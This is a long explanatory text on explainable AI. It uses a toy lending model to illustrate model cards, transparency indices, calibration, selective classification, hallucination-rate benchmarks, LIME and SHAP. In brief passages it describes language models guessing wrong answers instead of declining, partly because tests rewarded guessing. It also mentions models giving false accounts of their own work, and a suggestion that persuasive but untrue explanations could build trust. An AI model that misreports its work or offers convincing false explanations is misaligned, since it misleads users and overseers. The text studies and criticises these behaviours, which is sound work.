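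Critics have replied that many tasks have no interpretable alternative. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, accept this for large language models, which have no known version that is interpretable by design, and add that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Rudin's 2018 paper drew mainly on criminal justice, medicine, energy and finance, where she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box.

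Others doubt that interpretable models are accurate enough. For data in tables, recent evidence mostly favours Rudin:

- *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that makes each prediction as a weighted average of past cases, with weights that anyone can inspect. Its accuracy over 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of its black-box counterpart.
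- *XNNTab* (2025) reports an interpretable neural network that beat standard interpretable models on nearly every dataset tested. It matched the black boxes on some datasets and fell slightly behind the best of them on others.
- *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks, in which opaque models were more accurate but the penalty for choosing an interpretable one was limited.

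The first of these results calls for some caution, because a lender using that model could see which past borrowers counted towards a decision, but a neural network would still determine which borrowers count as similar. The same review describes a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The study also found that interpretable models had no inherent advantage in explainability, which is a problem for Rudin's argument.

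Interpretable models can also be slow to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly search for very small models take significantly longer. Rudin had already acknowledged this problem, arguing that in high-stakes work computing time costs less than a flawed model.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate a black-box model, but argues that approximations can still help. It cites an experiment in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the software highlighted the parts of the X-ray that influenced its output. It also acknowledges experiments in which explanations made teams of people and AI perform worse. Explanations can therefore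 help, but not reliably, so a hospital would have to test them in its own setting.

Most of this criticism doesn't apply to Rudin's proposed rule, which covers only cases where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her stronger claim, that an explanation can't be trusted if it is sometimes wrong, is harder to defend if doctors make better decisions with such explanations.

### Three ways to relate the two words

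*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the literature as very difficult to follow, even for the survey's own writers, because papers titled "explainability" are sometimes about "interpretability" and vice versa. Researchers relate the two words in at least three ways.

Some researchers treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms. Miller writes, "I equate 'interpretability' with 'explainability'", and uses both to mean how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision.

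Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive property that comes from a model's design, and explainability as an active one that covers anything the model does to clarify how it works. They also describe an explanation as an interface between people and the decision maker.

A third group uses "interpretability" for the deeper kind of understanding. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) distinguish attempts at explanation, which aim to make decisions understandable to users, from attempts at interpretation, which aim to understand how a model works "from the inside out". In this usage, a neural network that nobody understands today could become interpretable if researchers worked out its mechanism, as those in mechanistic interpretability hope to do. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025)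 makes a similar distinction, in which interpretability concerns *how* a model made a decision and explainability concerns *why*.

Whether the loan model counts as explainable depends on the definition. Suppose the lender publishes its formula, but its system sends rejected applicants a letter containing only the word "Declined". Now suppose the lender keeps the formula secret, but its system sends each rejected applicant a correct reason, such as "You have a short credit history, and we approve only applicants who have both a steady income and a long history."

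| Usage | Formula public, letters give no reason | Formula secret, letters give the correct reason |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms (Miller) | Interpretable and explainable, to anyone who can follow the formula | Interpretable and explainable |
| Property and act (Barredo Arrieta and colleagues) | Interpretable, not explainable | Interpretable and explainable |
| Mechanism and decision (Afroogh and colleagues) | Interpretable, but nobody has attempted an explanation for users | Explainable, not interpretable to outsiders |

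Under the definition in the second row, the secret formula is still interpretable because secrecy doesn't change the model's design. Under the definition in the third row, it isn't interpretable, because applicants know what the lender decides but not how the points produce the decision. A regulator who required "interpretable" models would have to choose a definition before deciding whether this lender complies.

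### Whether an explanation has to be true

In her criticism, Rudin assumes that a false explanation is a bad one. Philosophers of science are less sure, because scientists often use false models to explain things.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, borrows a test from the philosophy of science, which says that an idealisation may distort only the things that make no difference to what it explains. The ideal gas law passes this test at low pressure and high temperature. It assumes that the particles in a gas don't interact, which is false, but under those conditions their interactions make almost no difference to how the gas behaves. Sullivan's example of a model that fails is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that treated deposits from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while deposits from farms travelled much further. This made the calculations easier but put too much of the blame on farms.

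The test works well on the loan model. The explanation "The lender approves anyone with a steady income" fails because it leaves out credit history, which makes the difference for 20 rejected applicants. The rival formula, with 25 points for each input and no bonus, is wrong about the points but gets every decision right, so it passes as an explanation of the decisions. It passes only while the cut-off stays at 80, so a harmless simplification can become harmful even if nobody edits the explanation. If the lender lowered the cut-off to 75, the rival formula would approve everyone with a single favourable factor, while the real one would still decline them.

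Sullivan only partly defends current methods. She applied the test to the leading ways of scoring inputs and to counterfactual explanations, and found that they often fail it.

*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) offers a compromise over vocabulary. It argues that simplified models can give people an objective understanding of a black box, but that calling every such aid an "explanation" risks trivialising the word. Under this compromise, Rudin could keep her standard for explanations, while doctors and loan officers could keep using useful approximations under another name.

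Idealising is different from persuading, though some researchers blur the two. Scientists use the ideal gas law to simplify, not to reassure people. Miller suggests that if the goal is to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be better than the true cause. However, a rejected applicant given a convincing but false reason may spend a year fixing the wrong thing. At the other extreme, according to *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), designers who care only about faithfulness tend to produce explanations that no one can use.

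### New definitions, and calls to move on

Recent authors have tried to end the argument by redefining its terms. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, thinks the field's only consensus on how to achieve explainability "is a lack of one". Karimi argues that there is a correct answer to compare explanations with, namely the causal model that governs the system, although many people blame the disagreement on the absence of one. Karimi also argues that questions about data, models and decisions are all causal. For the lender's decisions, the causal model is the point formula. For a large neural network, researchers would first have to discover the causal model, which Karimi admits is hard.

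*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a definition that is easier to use. An explanation is a simpler stand-in for the system, built to answer a chosen set of causal questions about it and judged by how closely its answers match the system's. The choice of questions matters because incompatible explanations can do equally well on a poor set. If the only question is what the lender decides for each of the four types of applicant, the real formula and the rival one both score perfectly, but adding the question "What if the cut-off were 75?" distinguishes them.

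Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly 50 researchers that includes Karimi, want to abandon post-hoc explanation as a way to build users' trust, though they don't object to using the same tools for debugging. They argue, much as Rudin does, that if an explanation were completely faithful, the model would no longer be a black box. They favour verification instead, in which experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes without making claims about its inner workings. The lender would get its 72% accuracy figure from verification, but a rejected applicant would not learn why they were turned down, so verification can't replace explanation for the people who most often ask for one.

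Moshkovitz and colleagues would keep the term "explainable" but require researchers to justify using it. They regard explainability as more than a property of the model, since an explanation has value only if particular people can understand it and act on it. Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners suggests that the field is far from meeting this standard, as 23.5% either never evaluated whether their explanations were faithful or assumed that they were.

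### Questions for anyone who uses either word

No definition is generally accepted, so asking authors and vendors what they mean is more productive than arguing about which word is correct.

1. What are you explaining: a single output, the model's general behaviour, its mechanism, or how someone built and tested it?
2. To whom? An explanation that works for the engineer who trained the model may be useless to a loan officer, and the author should name the intended reader.
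3. For what purpose? A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, an auditor wants to find discrimination, and an engineer wants to fix a bug. The purpose also determines which simplifications are harmless.
4. How did you check it? The check should match the other three answers. If an author claims to reveal the mechanism, asking volunteers whether the explanation seems clear is the wrong test. If the claim is that explanations help loan officers, the author should have watched some loan officers use them.

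## Describing a model and stating its limits

The first two capabilities in Gartner's definition are describing a model and stating its strengths and weaknesses. A developer should describe the model first, because people need to know what it is for to tell whether a failure is a weakness. The loan model would be very poor at judging mortgages for companies, but that is a weakness only if someone intends to use it for them.

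### What goes in a description

A description should cover the model's purpose, its training data, its inputs and outputs, the uses its developer intends and rules out, its version, and its test results, including results for separate groups. A lender that makes small personal loans might describe its model like this.

| Item | Entry for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To approve or decline applications for small personal loans |
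| Training data | None: a person chose the points |
| Inputs | Steady income (yes/no), long credit history (yes/no) |
| Output | A score of 50, 60, 70 or 100, and a decision |
| Intended use | Applications from individuals with a credit record on file |
| Excluded uses | Business loans, mortgages, applicants whose records are missing |
| Version | 1.0, with a cut-off of 80 |
| Results | Right for 144 of 200 applicants (72%): 90% of those with both factors, 70% of those with neither, 40% of those with exactly one |

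The entry for inputs is the weakest. It doesn't define a steady income, so one clerk might enter 0 for a freelancer with ten good years and another might enter 1. The entry for the version matters because the lender could lower the cut-off to 70 without changing the formula. Then 20 more people would get loans, and every figure for the results would need checking again.

For a trained model, the training data entry matters much more. Someone who knows that a model was trained only on loans made in one region before a recession can make a good guess about where it will perform poorly.

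### Model cards, system cards and the EU's rules

The usual format for such a description is the model card, a short structured document that developers publish with a model. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, credit the researcher Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues with introducing it, as a way to report a model's details, intended uses, evaluation conditions and limitations. That was in 2019. The idea came from the nutrition labels on food and the datasheets that accompany electronic parts, according to Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*

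Most published model cards are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The card usually fills the model's main page, and its author can edit it at any time. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of the models there. Half of the cards had fewer than about 238 words, and the longest had about 2.8 million. Unlike food labels, which must contain what the law specifies, cards on Hugging Face have no standard content requirements.

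Companies that sell access to large language models often publish a system card, which is much longer than a model card. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. A system card typically reports tests for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and describes the model and the safeguards around it. Companies don't use the two names consistently, so a buyer has to read the document to find out whether it covers the model, the product or both.

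The EU has turned some of this into law. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) has three duties to document it:

- It must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request.
- It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do.
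- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Only the summary has to be public. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence owe only the summary, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A bank that buys a chatbot built on another company's model should therefore ask its vendor what the model's developer disclosed, because the vendor may hold documents that the public never sees. (The duty to explain decisions to the people they affect is a separate matter.)

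### How much developers disclose

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large model that many products can build on. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good disclosure. The indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; the model itself; and its distribution, use and effects. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. For six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, they gathered the information themselves, using AI agents to search and people to check the results.

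The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect this is because large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than those that had not.

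One finding about stated limits is that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions can look much stronger than it is, so without that disclosure readers can't tell how far to trust the published strengths.

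The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop is hard to interpret because the scoring changed. Stanford HAI, the university institute that reported the results, notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original criteria, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* says the researchers "raise the bar" for several indicators. Some of the decline does reflect less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, though its overall score was still well above average. The index also partly measures how much effort companies put into reporting, since those that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher.

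Smaller developers disclose far less about limits. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) downloaded all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 and searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics. They found such sections in 64,116 cards, or 14%. Of these, 52,983 still contained the default template, which asks the developer to fill in the risks, and others only referred to another card. Just 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, had any real information about risks, and removing duplicates left 2,672.

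The same method found risk sections in 17% of cards from October 2022, so risk reporting had not improved. More recently, Erfan and colleagues ran an automatic extraction tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It found an entry for limitations in 16.7% and a safety-risk assessment in 9.8%. The tool left some fields blank for every model, so it may have missed information in free text, and these figures could be somewhat low.

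Cards for popular models are more likely to include a limitations section. In the 2022 data, Liang and colleagues found one for 39% of the 100 most downloaded models, against 17.4% overall. In a small sample of popular cards, *Learning From the Best* (2026) found statements about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which examined 100 cards for depth as well as presence, reports that developers frequently mentioned limitations, bias and safety tests but rarely described them in depth.

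A decent model card takes little time to write. Liang and colleagues spent an average of 40 minutes on each card they added to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models. Forty minutes is enough to write down what people already know about a model, but not to test it and learn something new. That may be why Hugging Face users named limitations and uses as the hardest sections to write.

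Disclosures can also be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed for their models and the performance users got. Buyers should treat a model card's results as unverified claims and repeat at least a few of the tests on their own data.

### An accurate description may explain no decision

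Suppose the lender publishes the description above and every entry is true. An applicant with a steady income and a short credit history could learn that the model uses two inputs and has a cut-off of 80, but still couldn't work out why the lender said no, because the description doesn't include the points. Adding the formula would solve the problem for this model, since its formula is short enough to follow.

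Nothing comparable is available for a large neural network, though a good description can suggest a cause. If a chatbot was trained on very little Icelandic text, that might be why it gave a bad answer in Icelandic. Somebody would have to test this, because the chatbot may answer the same question just as badly in English.

Developers seldom try to fill this gap in the card itself. *AI Transparency Atlas* found no information on interpretability in more than 80 of the 100 sampled cards.

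### Finding where the errors are

Tests show a model's limits, and the simplest useful test is to break the results down by condition. A loan officer who knew only the loan model's average of 72% would trust the model too little for applicants with both factors and far too much for those with exactly one.

According to Liang and colleagues, model cards tend to give a single figure for a whole test set, which can hide systematic errors in particular groups. They contrast this with medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results by sex, race and age. Other groupings are also worth checking, and some may matter more, such as the level of background noise for a speech recogniser or the length of a document for a language model. Comparing groups for fairness needs further measures, which belong with the search for bias.

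Error analysis works in the other direction. The tester collects the wrong decisions, looks for what they have in common, guesses at a cause and then changes something to see whether the guess was right. The loan model makes 56 mistakes:

- 8 approved applicants with both factors would not repay.
- 24 declined applicants with neither factor would repay.
- 24 declined applicants with exactly one factor would repay.

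People with exactly one factor are a fifth of the applicants but account for 43% of the mistakes, which could mean the cut-off is too high. If the lender lowers it to 60, the model approves all 40 of these people and its accuracy rises to 76% (152 of 200), but the share of loans that fail doubles. The lender used to make 80 loans, of which 8 failed, and would now make 120, of which 24 would fail. Whether the high cut-off was a mistake depends on how much a failed loan costs compared with turning away a good customer, which accuracy doesn't measure.

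A real lender couldn't do this analysis from its own records, because they would show the 8 bad loans but not the 48 good customers it lost. The model is right on 90% of the loans the lender can follow. To estimate how many good customers it is losing, the lender could approve a small random sample of the people the model would decline and see how many repay. This costs money, but without it or a substitute, such as repayment data from other lenders, the lender can't know that the model's main weakness is turning away good customers.

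### Calibration

Many models give a probability with each answer. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the answers are right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

The loan model gives points instead of probabilities, and the points are not a reliable measure of confidence. Scores of 60 and 100 are both 20 points from the cut-off, but the model is right about 40% of applicants who score 60 and 90% of those who score 100. To get a probability, the lender has to look up what share of earlier applicants with each score repaid their loans: 30% at 50 points, 60% at 60 or 70, and 90% at 100.

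Suppose a vendor claims that 95% of applicants who score 100 will repay, but only 90% do. The claim is overconfident. Among 80 such applicants, the lender would expect 4 bad loans and get 8. If it had set aside money for 4, it would have half of what it needed.

The usual summary measure sorts cases into groups by stated probability and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group) × |stated probability − actual rate|

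If the vendor's other probabilities are exactly right, the only gap is 5 percentage points for the 80 people who score 100. They make up 40% of applicants, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 5 = 2 percentage points. A buyer who saw only this figure might well be satisfied, although the error falls entirely on the people who get the loans.

A figure can also be right for a whole population but wrong for each group within it. Suppose 20 of the 80 approved applicants are self-employed, and 5 of them fail to repay, along with 3 of the other 60. The lender's corrected figure of 90% is still right for the 80 as a whole, but the repayment rate is 75% for the self-employed and 95% for the rest. The vendor's claim was therefore right about most of the borrowers but badly wrong about the self-employed.

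Good calibration doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave every applicant a 60% chance of repaying would be perfectly calibrated, since 120 of the 200 do repay, but it wouldn't help a lender choose between them. Calibration measured on a small sample is also unreliable. The toy model's rates are exact because its 200 applicants are the whole population. A real lender with 80 loans and a true repayment rate of 95% would see 8 or more defaults about one time in 20 by chance, so it should collect more cases before concluding that its predictions are overconfident.

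### Inputs the model was not built for

All of these figures come from cases like the ones in the test. Phillips and colleagues also want a system to detect cases unlike those. Software can do the easy checks without machine learning, such as rejecting an application with a missing field, an impossible date or a loan amount outside the permitted range.

Some cases are harder to detect because the inputs look normal. Someone who moved to the country last year may have 15 years of good credit history abroad. The clerk finds no local record and enters 0, which is one of the most common inputs. Analyzing the model's two inputs could not reveal the problem, because neither includes the foreign credit history. The lender would have to change the form, for example by adding a third option, "no record found", that sends the application to a person.

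For images or text, developers can measure how far a new input is from the training examples, often by comparing the patterns of activity that the new input and the examples produce inside the network. They can also treat a low stated probability as a warning. Both methods help, but neither is reliable enough alone, because neural networks sometimes give very confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training, and an input can be unusual in a way that doesn't affect the answer.

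Sometimes the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs stay the same. In a recession, fewer applicants with a steady income and a long credit history would repay their loans, even though their applications would look the same as before. The change would appear only in the repayment data, which arrives months later.

### Letting the model decline

Once the lender knows where the model is unreliable, it can pass those cases to a person and let the model decide the rest. Researchers call this selective classification, and the share of cases that the model decides is its coverage. The table shows three policies for the loan model, all with the original cut-off of 80.

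| The model decides applicants who score | People decided | Coverage | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 200 | 100% | 72% |
| 50 or 100 | 160 | 80% | 80% |
| 100 only | 80 | 40% | 90% |

Under the middle policy, the model declines the 80 people with neither factor and approves the 80 with both. These decisions are correct for 56 people in the first group and 72 in the second, or 128 out of 160. The other 40 people go to a loan officer.

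Accuracy rises under these policies because the model leaves out the cases it gets wrong most often, not because the model itself improves. An accuracy figure for a system that can decline cases is therefore meaningless without its coverage, the share of cases it decides. A vendor could advertise 90% accuracy by having the model decide only the applicants who score 100, leaving the bank's staff to decide the other 60%.

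The lender's overall accuracy also depends on the loan officer, so the 80% figure doesn't describe it. If the officer followed the model's old rule and declined all 40, overall accuracy would return to 72%. To bring it to 80%, the officer would have to get 32 of the 40 right. That would be difficult, because these are the hard cases and the officer may have little more information than the model had. Passing cases on is only worthwhile if the officer can find out something new, for instance by telephoning the applicant.

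The 40 people, who all have exactly one favourable factor, also wait longer for an answer. The lender should check who they are, because if most of them are young, young people would be waiting longest.

### How often language models guess

Nobody can list a chatbot's errors type by type, as they can for the loan model, so testers have to use a sample of questions. AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is one of the more useful samples because it records whether a model declines to answer when it can't answer correctly.

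*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The questions came from academic and industry sources. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting faulty ones. The current version has 3,000 questions. A model gets one attempt at each, answers in its own words and can't use tools such as web search (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

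Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The calculation leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. For the rest, it gives the share on which the model produced a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. In November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models were working at their maximum effort setting and the Google models at high effort. (The setting controls how much work a model does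 before it answers.)

These differences are large, but they don't show that Argon is the most reliable of the four, because the rate doesn't measure how much each model knows. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate in the whole test, at 8%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These figures give a rough estimate of what happens when each model is asked 100 questions. The table adds Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest net score, and leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra because the firm's announcement ranks its accuracy second to Fable's without giving a figure. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

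| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

Fable guesses more often than Opus on questions it can't answer correctly, but it gives fewer wrong answers overall because there are far fewer such questions for it. The last column is probably what most users mean when they ask how often a model is wrong, and it ranks the models differently from the guessing rate.

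Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score counts one wrong answer as cancelling one right one, and Fable scores highest by a wide margin. If a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right one does good, Carbon scores higher than Fable, and at about four times, Argon ties with Carbon. A person looking for ideas to check later might choose Fable. A pharmacist looking up doses might prefer Argon and accept getting no answer half the time.

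The same arithmetic suggests why models guess. Under ordinary marking, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a mark on average, and declining to answer scores nothing, so guessing is always the better choice. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests marked this way have encouraged models, and the laboratories that train them, to attempt every question. If a wrong answer loses one mark, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. If a wrong answer loses three marks, *p* must be above three quarters.

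Models have become much better at these questions. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. A year later, Fable gives more than six right answers for every wrong one, even with the easiest questions removed.

The guessing rate has other gaps:

- It covers recall of facts, mainly in English and without web search. It contains no information about how often a model misreads a contract, makes a mistake in a calculation or gives a false account of its own work.
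- It averages over all six fields. A hospital should look at the results for health, which Artificial Analysis reports separately.
- It doesn't measure calibration, although Jackson and colleagues use the word "calibration" for what they test. It records only whether a model answered, and nothing about whether the model was right 80% of the time when it claimed to be 80% sure.
- It doesn't identify which answers are wrong. A user who knows that 13% of Fable's answers to hard questions are false still has to check all of them.

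The term "hallucination rate" is also confusing because other people use it for other measures. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed the figure to 2% within hours, Fortune (2026) reported. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 51% that month. The two companies' figures are too far apart to be measures of the same thing, so a buyer who sees either one should ask which questions the testers used and what they divided by.

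### Keeping the limits up to date

A stated limit applies to one version of a model, with particular settings, on a particular date. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra guessed 51% of the time when it couldn't answer, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the revised questions in October, its rate was 50%. The rate rose to 59% in November with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, even though that model scored higher on the firm's general index of ability. If a company had written "guesses about half the time when it can't answer" into its staff handbook in October, the statement would have been out of date within weeks. The company might not have thought to check, since people expect an upgrade to be better at everything. Changing a model's settings can also change the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium.

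A stated limit can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Suppose that next year the lender receives 40 applications from people with neither factor, 40 from people with both, and 120 from people with exactly one. Each type of applicant repays at the same rate as before. The model is now right about 28 people in the first group, 36 in the second and 48 in the third, or 112 out of 200. Its accuracy has fallen from 72% to 56% only because more of the applicants have exactly one factor, and the model is less accurate for them. A published figure of 72% would now be wrong, but a lender that had published the results by group could calculate the new figure as soon as it knew how many applicants were in each group.

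Boilerplate warnings are too vague to go out of date. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers such as "not intended for production" in 89% of the completed limitations sections for the 100 most popular models in the 2022 data. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, and it may be important for a medical model, but it would apply equally to thousands of other models and doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

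Rao and colleagues compared the risks described in model cards with real incidents in a public database. They found that developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias and safety, while the largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation. Developers have more difficulty predicting these risks because they depend on what people do with a model, so the organisation that deploys the model has to add limits of its own.

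A useful statement of a model's limits gives the conditions under which it fails, the evidence and the action to take. For the loan model, "This model may make errors and should not replace human judgement" could become: "We tested version 1.0 on 200 applicants, with the cut-off set at 80. For people with exactly one of the two factors, 24 of 40 decisions were wrong. Send these applications to a loan officer. Repeat the test if the cut-off changes or if this group makes up more than 30% of applicants."

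## Attributing an output to its inputs

A description of a model and its limits can leave a single decision unexplained. Most explainability software is designed to explain such decisions through feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in one output. Many people use "explainable AI" to mean only this. The three best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. They define "share" differently, so their numbers for the same loan decision can differ in size, order and even sign.

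### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

LIME comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). A model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply around any one input, so LIME describes only the neighbourhood. It needs no access to the model's internals and works in four steps:

1. Perturb: make many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image.
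2. Query: run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Weight: give the copies more weight the closer they are to the original.
4. Fit: find the simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, that best matches the recorded outputs.

In symbols, if *f* is the original model, *x* the input and *z* an altered copy, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

sum over copies of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where π(*z*) = exp(−distance(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

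The number σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation.

The loan model has only four possible applicants, so LIME can query all of them. Take the applicant with a steady income and a short history, who scored 70. The applicant with neither factor and the applicant with both each differ from this one in one input, and the applicant with only a long history differs in two. Suppose each difference halves an applicant's weight in the fit. The best-fitting weighted sum then gives about 27 points for a steady income and 23 for a long history. Weighting the applicants differently would give different numbers.

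| Weight after one difference | Steady income | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearness ignored) | 30 | 20 |
| 1/2 | 26.7 | 23.3 |
| 1/10 | 21.8 | 28.2 |

Income matters more in a wide neighbourhood and history matters more in a narrow one, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME's users choose these settings by rule of thumb. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME's explanations are themselves uncertain.

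The fitted sum is also only an approximation. With weights of one half, it scores this applicant at 72 instead of 70, because a plain sum cannot represent the bonus. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend measuring the fit and showing it to the user. They also tested LIME on models simple enough that the words they relied on, at most ten per review, could be read off directly. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. Some behaviour cannot be explained this way. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", greying out patches will not show that the colour is responsible.

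### SHAP: sharing out the difference from the average

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee treat the inputs as the players, and the difference between the output being explained and the model's average output as the winnings.

The calculation reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. Since the size of the change can depend on what is already known, it averages over every possible order. For a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

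φ*ᵢ* = sum over sets *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, once *v* is settled, only one set of shares has all three of these properties:

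- Local accuracy: the average plus the shares equals the output.
- Missingness: an input that is absent from the case gets a share of zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that an input contributes more, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, its share doesn't fall.

Much of SHAP's authority comes from this proof. But the proof doesn't determine which *v* to use, and most models can't run with an input missing, so somebody has to decide what to put in its place.

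The 200 loan applicants score 73 on average, so the applicant who scored 70 is 3 points below. One way to fill in an unknown credit history, called the interventional version, is to draw it from all 200 applicants, half of whom have a long one. For an applicant with a steady income, the expected score is then halfway between 70 and 100, or 85. The conditional version draws only from applicants who match what is already known about this one. Of the 100 applicants with a steady income, 80 have a long history and score 100, and the other 20 score 70, so the expected score is 94.

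| Inputs known | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 73 |
| Steady income | 85 | 94 |
| Short history | 60 | 54 |
| Both | 70 | 70 |

In the interventional version, revealing income first raises the expected score by 12, from 73 to 85, and revealing it second raises the score by 10, from 60 to 70. Income's share is the average, +11. Revealing history lowers the expected score by 13 if it comes first and by 15 if it comes second, so history's share is −14.

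In the conditional version, income adds 21 or 16, an average of +18.5. History subtracts 19 or 24, an average of −21.5.

Both pairs add up to −3, as they must. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) lists published work supporting each version, and notes that in practice people use the interventional version to approximate the conditional one. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, then suggested the easier interventional calculation for cases where the inputs are independent. The lender's two inputs usually match, so they are far from independent.

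The applicant probably wants to know something else. A long credit history would raise the score from 70 to 100, a gain of 30, and neither version gives that number. A reader who took −14 to mean "a long history would win back 14 points" would expect a score of 84 after the change. (That happens to be enough for a loan. With a cut-off of 90 it would not be, and the reader would wrongly give up.)

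Exact SHAP values also take a lot of computation. A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion subsets to average over, so software uses sampling or shortcuts for particular kinds of model. One of these methods, Kernel SHAP, is a version of LIME with weights chosen so that the fitted coefficients are Shapley values.

### Credit for an input the model never reads

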